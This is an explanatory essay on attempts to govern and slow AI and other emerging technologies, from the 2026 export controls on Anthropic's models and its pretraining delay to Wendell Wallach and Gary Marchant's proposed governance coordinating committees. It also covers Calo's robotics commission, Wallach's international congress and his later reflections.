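### Two attempts to slow AI in 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent a letter to Anthropic, an American company that makes large language models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required the company to get a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or giving any foreign person access to them, including its own foreign employees. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that officials feared hostile users could get round the models' safeguards. Anthropic responded to the letter by suspending both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic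 restored access the next day.

The government had shown that it could stop the deployment of a named product almost at once. It had not stopped development, because the letter governed who could use two finished models and did not apply to other companies. It also did not act much like a central bank. It did not publish the order or its reasons, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) pointed out, and Anthropic maintained that the weaknesses were minor and common to other models. Outsiders could not tell whether the order was timely restraint or the kind of irrational reaction Wallach feared, though no disaster had preceded it.

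The episode may affect the speed of deployment for longer than the suspension did. Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its future models before release. According to the Federation of American Scientists, an executive order that month had already created a voluntary review of up to 30 days and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. Lawfare reported that an earlier draft allowed 90 days, but critics objected that this would slow American developers in the race with China. By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was treating the result as licensing in practice, under a framework that the administration had not made public. A regular review is closer to modulation than a sudden ban is, but companies cannot easily plan around terms they have not seen.

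In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data, by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment, or how reliably it behaves as intended, and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. No incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement, in which Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

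The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), estimated the effect with its forecasting model. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reported that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, probably a slight underestimate. The delay stopped pretraining but not other research. Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for AI research. In the same forecasting model, this shorter wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four, if the rule lasted throughout the period of rapid progress. These estimates are uncertain and come from a group that wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does,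 but they suggest that the choice of stage matters more than the length of the pause.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected a complete halt to AI development and asked for legislation to pace it. He proposed a legal waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, that a qualified agency could lengthen. The length of this period is the closest thing so far to an interest rate for technology, since it is a single number that officials can adjust. The agency would still have to decide when AI development was overheating, and an American rule would not slow laboratories in China.

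Anthropic's six-week delay barely slowed development. But Wallach's first reason for restraint is that safety is neglected, and the company delayed to work on safety. If that work prevents a serious accident, the delay will have achieved what he wanted from restraint with almost no loss of speed. Lawmakers might therefore do better to require certain safeguards before each new stage than to look for the right pace.

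## From the article to a coordinating committee and A Dangerous Master

In 2011 Wallach doubted that existing policy mechanisms could manage the cumulative effect of converging technologies, and he mentioned "new mechanisms" without describing any. On 6 March 2012 he and Gary Marchant proposed one at an Arizona State University workshop, in a paper titled "Proposal for a Governance Coordination Committee". They published the idea in a 2013 chapter, *Governing the Governance of Emerging Technologies*, and Wallach cited the workshop paper in a 2014 chapter, *Ethics, Law, and Governance in the Development of Robots*.

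A governance coordinating committee would monitor one emerging technology and coordinate the people and organisations that govern it. In a 2013 abstract, Wallach and Marchant called it an "issue manager" and wanted one for each technology. They suggested trying it first with robotics or synthetic biology (the engineering of new organisms). *Coordinating Technology Governance*, their 2015 article in the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*, gives a fuller account.

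### What the committee would do

Marchant and Wallach's main example in the magazine was nanotechnology, engineering on a microscopic scale. In the 2000s, American agencies, standards bodies, university centres, companies and campaign groups produced more than a dozen significant soft-law programmes to govern it, but nobody reconciled these with one another or with the law. Wallach's diagnosis had shifted since 2011: he and Marchant still thought that regulation was too slow, but they now saw plenty of tools that nobody was coordinating.

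In slides for a May 2013 talk in Phoenix, Marchant and Wallach summed up the committee's work as monitoring, managing and modulating. To monitor a technology, the staff would collect the existing rules and programmes for it and look for gaps, overlaps and contradictions. They would also keep a public store of other people's research, without producing new data themselves, and tell journalists which harms were close and which were speculative.

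Managing means getting the interested parties to fill a gap. The magazine article gives the example of drones in American airspace. The committee might point out problems the Federal Aviation Administration would not deal with, then work out with industry, legislatures and advocacy groups how to oversee privacy and surveillance, and who should pay.

Marchant and Wallach take the idea of modulating from the 2011 article and repeat its comparison with an economy almost word for word. The committee could try to speed up a technology by helping to coordinate research funding, develop shared test methods or bring companies together to sort out patents that block one another. Its only means of slowing a technology down would be advice and persuasion.

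The committee would have no legal powers and would have to avoid taking over regulators' work. Its mandate would be to try soft law first and to propose legislation only when nothing else was possible or sufficient. Marchant and Wallach thought this order would give it some bargaining power. It could tell an industry that the alternative to regulating itself was a more bureaucratic law. Legislators would also take its proposals seriously because they knew it had tried other remedies.

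Suppose such a committee had existed when the hospital bought its lifting robot. The committee's staff might have noticed that nobody required the software firm to keep records of what its program learned on the ward. They could have asked the maker, the software firm, hospitals and patients' groups to agree on a standard for such records, and told them that the committee would otherwise recommend a law. With such records, the patient with the broken hip would have had some evidence. But the software firm would agree only if it believed legislators would act, and one of the main reasons for having a committee was that lawmaking is slow.

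The slides also list "lowering liability" as one of the committee's means of influence, presumably as a reward for companies that cooperate. Marchant and Wallach did not explain how this would fit with Wallach's principle that designers, sellers and users of a system should be accountable for it. They left lowering liability out of the magazine version.

### Members, money and the authors' own doubts

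Marchant and Wallach wanted a coordinating committee to have a respected leader, a staff, and a steering group drawn from government, industry, campaign groups, science, social science and the public. They contrasted this with the expert committees of the US National Research Council, in which 12 to 20 specialists without a direct stake meet for a year or two and write a consensus report. A coordinating committee would deal openly with the stakeholders, sometimes hundreds of organisations, and would not expect them to agree.

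They offered several ways to pay for the committee: legislation, a private foundation, industry membership fees, or a mixture like that of the Health Effects Institute, which the Environmental Protection Agency and carmakers fund together. Relying on fees alone was risky, because the closest precedent they could find, the International Council on Nanotechnology, got most of its money from industry members paying $50,000 a year each, and this made some campaign groups reluctant to join.

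The authors asked where the committee would get its authority, who would choose its members and to whom it would answer, and they admitted that readers might find the plan "too complicated, hopelessly naive, or perhaps both". They also saw that the committee would struggle to gain credibility without influence, which itself depends on credibility. They therefore proposed recruiting people who already had a reputation, such as retired leaders of industry, government, the military or universities. They advised starting with young fields such as AI and synthetic biology, because the parties to a dispute as bitter as the one over genetically modified crops may no longer see any benefit in cooperating.

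They answered the charge of naivety by saying that governments can carry out complicated solutions once they fully recognise a need, but conceded that this recognition often comes only after a tragedy. The concession is awkward for a body meant to prevent tragedies, though it's also a fair argument for a cheap pilot project.

A separate committee for each technology is also an odd response to Wallach's 2011 worry about the combined effects of many technologies. Marchant and Wallach briefly addressed this by suggesting a council where representatives of the different committees would share information and look for problems that arise when technologies converge. For example, a robotic arm that a paralysed patient controls through a brain implant would presumably involve two committees and the council.

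### Two proposals about robots in 2014

Ryan Calo, by then at the University of Washington, worried about ignorance in government. His paper for the Brookings Institution think tank, *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission* (2014), begins with complaints from Toyota customers that their cars accelerated on their own. Some experts suspected the software. The federal road-safety agency lacked the expertise to find out, so it asked NASA, which cleared the software in February 2011. In Nevada, legislators' first law on driverless cars defined them so broadly that it covered ordinary cars with crash-avoidance systems, and the state had to replace the definition.

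Calo proposed a small federal agency of engineers and experts in law and policy. It would direct money to basic research, advise other agencies and lawmakers, bring interested parties together and file briefs in court cases about complex machines. He did not want it to make or enforce rules, at least at first, but he thought it could eventually become the core of an agency that regulated robotics.

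Both bodies would advise and bring people together, and neither would begin as a regulator. Calo's commission would have its own technical experts and a secure place in government, which would answer some of the questions about money and authority that Marchant and Wallach left open. But Congress would have to create an agency. A coordinating committee could start with a foundation grant, and it could cover neuroscience or synthetic biology as easily as robotics. Marchant and Wallach cited Calo's plan as one of several signs that people in different fields wanted a coordinator.

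Calo granted that existing bodies, such as the White House science office, could do the job in theory, but he thought scattered expertise would make less sense as robotics grew. A reply in Robohub's *When it comes to regulating robotics, multiple questions are at issue* (2014) pointed out that he had not mentioned the National Robotics Initiative, two congressional caucuses or the White House's own coordination work. The same complaint would apply to a robotics coordinating committee, perhaps more strongly. Marchant and Wallach themselves wrote that having many coordinators for one technology defeats the purpose of a central hub.

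Wallach's chapter of the same year reviews the history of robotics and AI, separates roboethics from machine ethics, and ends by proposing more monitoring and oversight of the robotics and AI industry. The chapter cites the 2012 workshop paper, so Wallach probably had the committee in mind. It also cites studies of security weaknesses in household robots, cars and implanted medical devices. Security is a more concrete reason for overseeing robots and implants together than the science they share.

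### What the book kept and what it added

Basic Books published *A Dangerous Master* in June 2015. The title comes from Christian Lous Lange, a Norwegian peace activist of the 1920s, who called technology a good servant but a dangerous master. Wallach wrote the book to introduce general readers to the new technologies and the disputes about them.

At the launch, Wallach predicted that over the next 20 years new technologies would make possible a dramatic increase in social disruption, health and economic crises, environmental damage and personal tragedies. Besides the lag in oversight, he blamed people's reliance on complex systems they barely understand and the many ways each technology can go wrong. He said he hoped the prediction would lead people to prove him wrong. That makes the prediction hard to test, because if disasters stay rare, he may have been mistaken or people may have listened.

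His remedies went well beyond law. He wanted ethicists to join design teams, and he wanted engineers to decide, while designing a system, who would be responsible if it failed, much as they check that a part will not overheat. He also suggested building safeguards into the technology, such as genes that stop a modified plant from reproducing. He doubted that an arms-control treaty would work for weapons that choose and kill their own targets, since an owner could change a few lines of code after the inspectors left. He proposed instead that the world treat such killing as evil in itself, as it now treats slavery.

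The table compares these ideas with those of the 2011 article.

| Subject | 2011 article | *A Dangerous Master* and its launch talk | When the idea appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of technologies | Robots and neurotechnologies, among other converging fields | A broad survey that includes geoengineering and augmented reality | Convergence already present in 2011; the broad survey new in the book |
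| Fear of a "juggernaut" | A fear that Wallach attributes to the public | Public disquiet, a "techstorm" and a 20-year forecast of harm | Public fear already present in 2011; the forecast new in the book |
| Responsibility | Those who design, market and deploy systems must answer for them | The same principle, with responsibility as part of a design | Principle already present in 2011; the design rule developed later |
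| Transformation of human beings | Techno sapiens, and a ban on technologies that take away free will | Gene editing and longer lives | Subject already present in 2011; the talk does not repeat the ban |
| Speed | Law and policy should modulate it | The same, with inflection points as chances to intervene | Modulation already present in 2011; inflection points developed later |
| Oversight bodies | Unspecified "new mechanisms" | Governance coordinating committees | Developed later, from 2012 |

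Wallach's 2015 talk follows the 2011 article most closely on public fear and on speed. He used the same four examples of public unease, from cloning to growth hormone in sport. He also repeated the sentence about modulating development, but changed "the central role" of ethics, law and policy to "a central role". One word in a spoken sentence is slight evidence of a change in his view, but the weaker claim suits a book with many other remedies.

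Techno sapiens received less attention. Wallach included them in his article on the "combinatorial impact" of emerging technologies, which proposed coordinating committees to deal with the broader effects on society. But at the book launch, he spoke far more about disasters, weapons and jobs than about altered minds.

### From a committee to a congress

In 2016 Wallach began a project to apply the committee model to AI and robotics internationally. Wallach and Marchant (2018) explained in *An Agile Ethical/Legal Model for the International and National Governance of AI* that the plan was to start with one global committee and several national or regional ones. They used "agile governance" to mean oversight that can change about as quickly as the technology does.

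The 2018 paper also suggests ways to enforce soft law indirectly. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) already acts against companies that break their public promises, because doing so deceives consumers. If a company publicly adopted a code of practice the committee helped to write, the FTC could punish it for breaking the code. Courts could treat the code as evidence of what a careful company does, insurers could require compliance before selling cover, and research funders and journals could require it before funding or publishing work. These sanctions are real, but the FTC could use its power only against companies that had made a promise, so a cautious company might not make one.

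Wallach and Marchant proposed a global congress as the first step, with guidelines for opaque algorithms on its agenda. Wallach then organised the International Congress for the Governance of AI with Jim Clark of the World Technology Network and the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs. After planning meetings in New York and Geneva, they scheduled it for 16–18 April 2020 at the National Museum in Prague, according to GoodAI's *Report from the Expert Workshop on International Governance of AI* (2020). Six weeks before the opening, the pandemic forced them to postpone it. The World Technology Network's *International Congress for the Governance of Artifical Intelligence (ICGAI)* gives May 2021 as the new date for Prague, but the organisers held two online sessions that spring instead.

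At the first of these, in March 2021, Wallach said that nobody had imagined the congress would have legislative authority. He described its main proposal, a Global Governance Network for AI, which came from a Stanford workshop with 20 to 25 experts from governments, universities, Microsoft and Google. The network would help governments and companies cooperate with people whose lives AI affects but who have little say in its use. In the transcript, Carnegie Council's *Catalyzing Cooperation* (2021), he noted that the UN secretary-general was planning an advisory body that looked "very similar", and asked whether it would ever exist and whether it would be effective. The second session, Carnegie Council's *ICGAI* (2021), discussed who should have a voice in such bodies.

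The workshops and the two online sessions took place, but the larger institutions do not seem to have followed. ICGAI now describes the congress as an initiative that ran from 2018 to 2021 and the network as a proposal that grew out of it. There is no sign that anyone set up the pilot committee or its global counterpart.

The United Nations did create its advisory body, whose 39 experts issued a preliminary report in December 2023. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), which is separate from the Carnegie Council, pointed out that the experts left open whether the world needed individual institutions or a network of them. Wallach said in 2021 that his group's ideas had contributed to the UN's plans, but also that many other people were making similar proposals, so it is hard to know how much credit he deserves. The UN has since moved on to a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and *Guidance for the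 New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) proposed an agenda and a structure for it.

By September 2023 Wallach wanted something stronger than a coordinating committee. Kaspersen and Wallach's (2023) submission to the UN, *Envisioning Modalities for AI Governance*, proposed a global AI observatory. It would keep registers of harmful incidents, new and expected uses, the history of AI systems, and the origins of data, code and models. They also wanted a body with limited enforcement powers alongside it.

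Two of Wallach's earlier positions had changed. In 2015 he and Marchant wanted companies as essential partners, but in 2023 he and Kaspersen wanted only companies' technical advice and gave them no final say over norms or enforcement. The committee was also supposed to prefer soft law to legislation, but a paper in the submission by Wallach, Anka Reuel and Kaspersen treats soft law as the option left when governments are too slow to agree on binding rules.

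### Wallach's later judgement

Sentient Publications reissued *A Dangerous Master* in 2024 with a new preface, dated 6 November 2023. In it, Wallach judged that the book still worked as an introduction, but he listed some failures. He had not fully covered the rise of digital wealth and the power of its owners, and clean energy had become cheaper much faster than he expected. He had anticipated a pandemic without giving a date, and when one came, the main contribution of emerging technologies was a new kind of vaccine. He knew of no clear evidence that a modified organism had caused a major crisis, though he mentioned the rumours of a laboratory leak in Wuhan.

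Wallach discussed power again in a June 2024 interview, Carnegie Council's *The Intersection of AI, Ethics, & Humanity, with Wendell Wallach*. He said that if he were adding chapters, they would deal with power and with the people technology leaves out. He feared "corporate capture", in which companies confuse legislators, help pay for their campaigns and end up controlling what gets regulated. This is a serious problem for the committee proposed in 2015, because the proposal relied on the threat of legislation to make industry cooperate, and companies that can shape legislation have less reason to fear it.

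He was no more confident about governments. He said the congress had shrunk to "a relatively small event", and he could not tell whether the United States and China wanted international rules or only wanted to appear to. He still thought some international governance was necessary.

Later that month, in *An ethos for the future with Wendell Wallach* (Byford and Wallach, 2024), he told the podcaster Ben Byford that the computational theory of mind was too simple an account of what a mind is. In 2011 he had described that theory as driving hopes for artificial intelligence. He also told Byford that many computer scientists were again pushing back their forecasts of human-level AI. That remark has dated quickly, but faster progress does not settle whether the computational theory is too simple.

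Wallach told the Carnegie Council interviewer that he was both an optimist and a pessimist, and that his job had been to point out what others were neglecting. For years he had asked audiences whether the benefits of a technology would outweigh its risks. Opinions differed among audiences, but most people usually raised their hands to say it was not yet clear.
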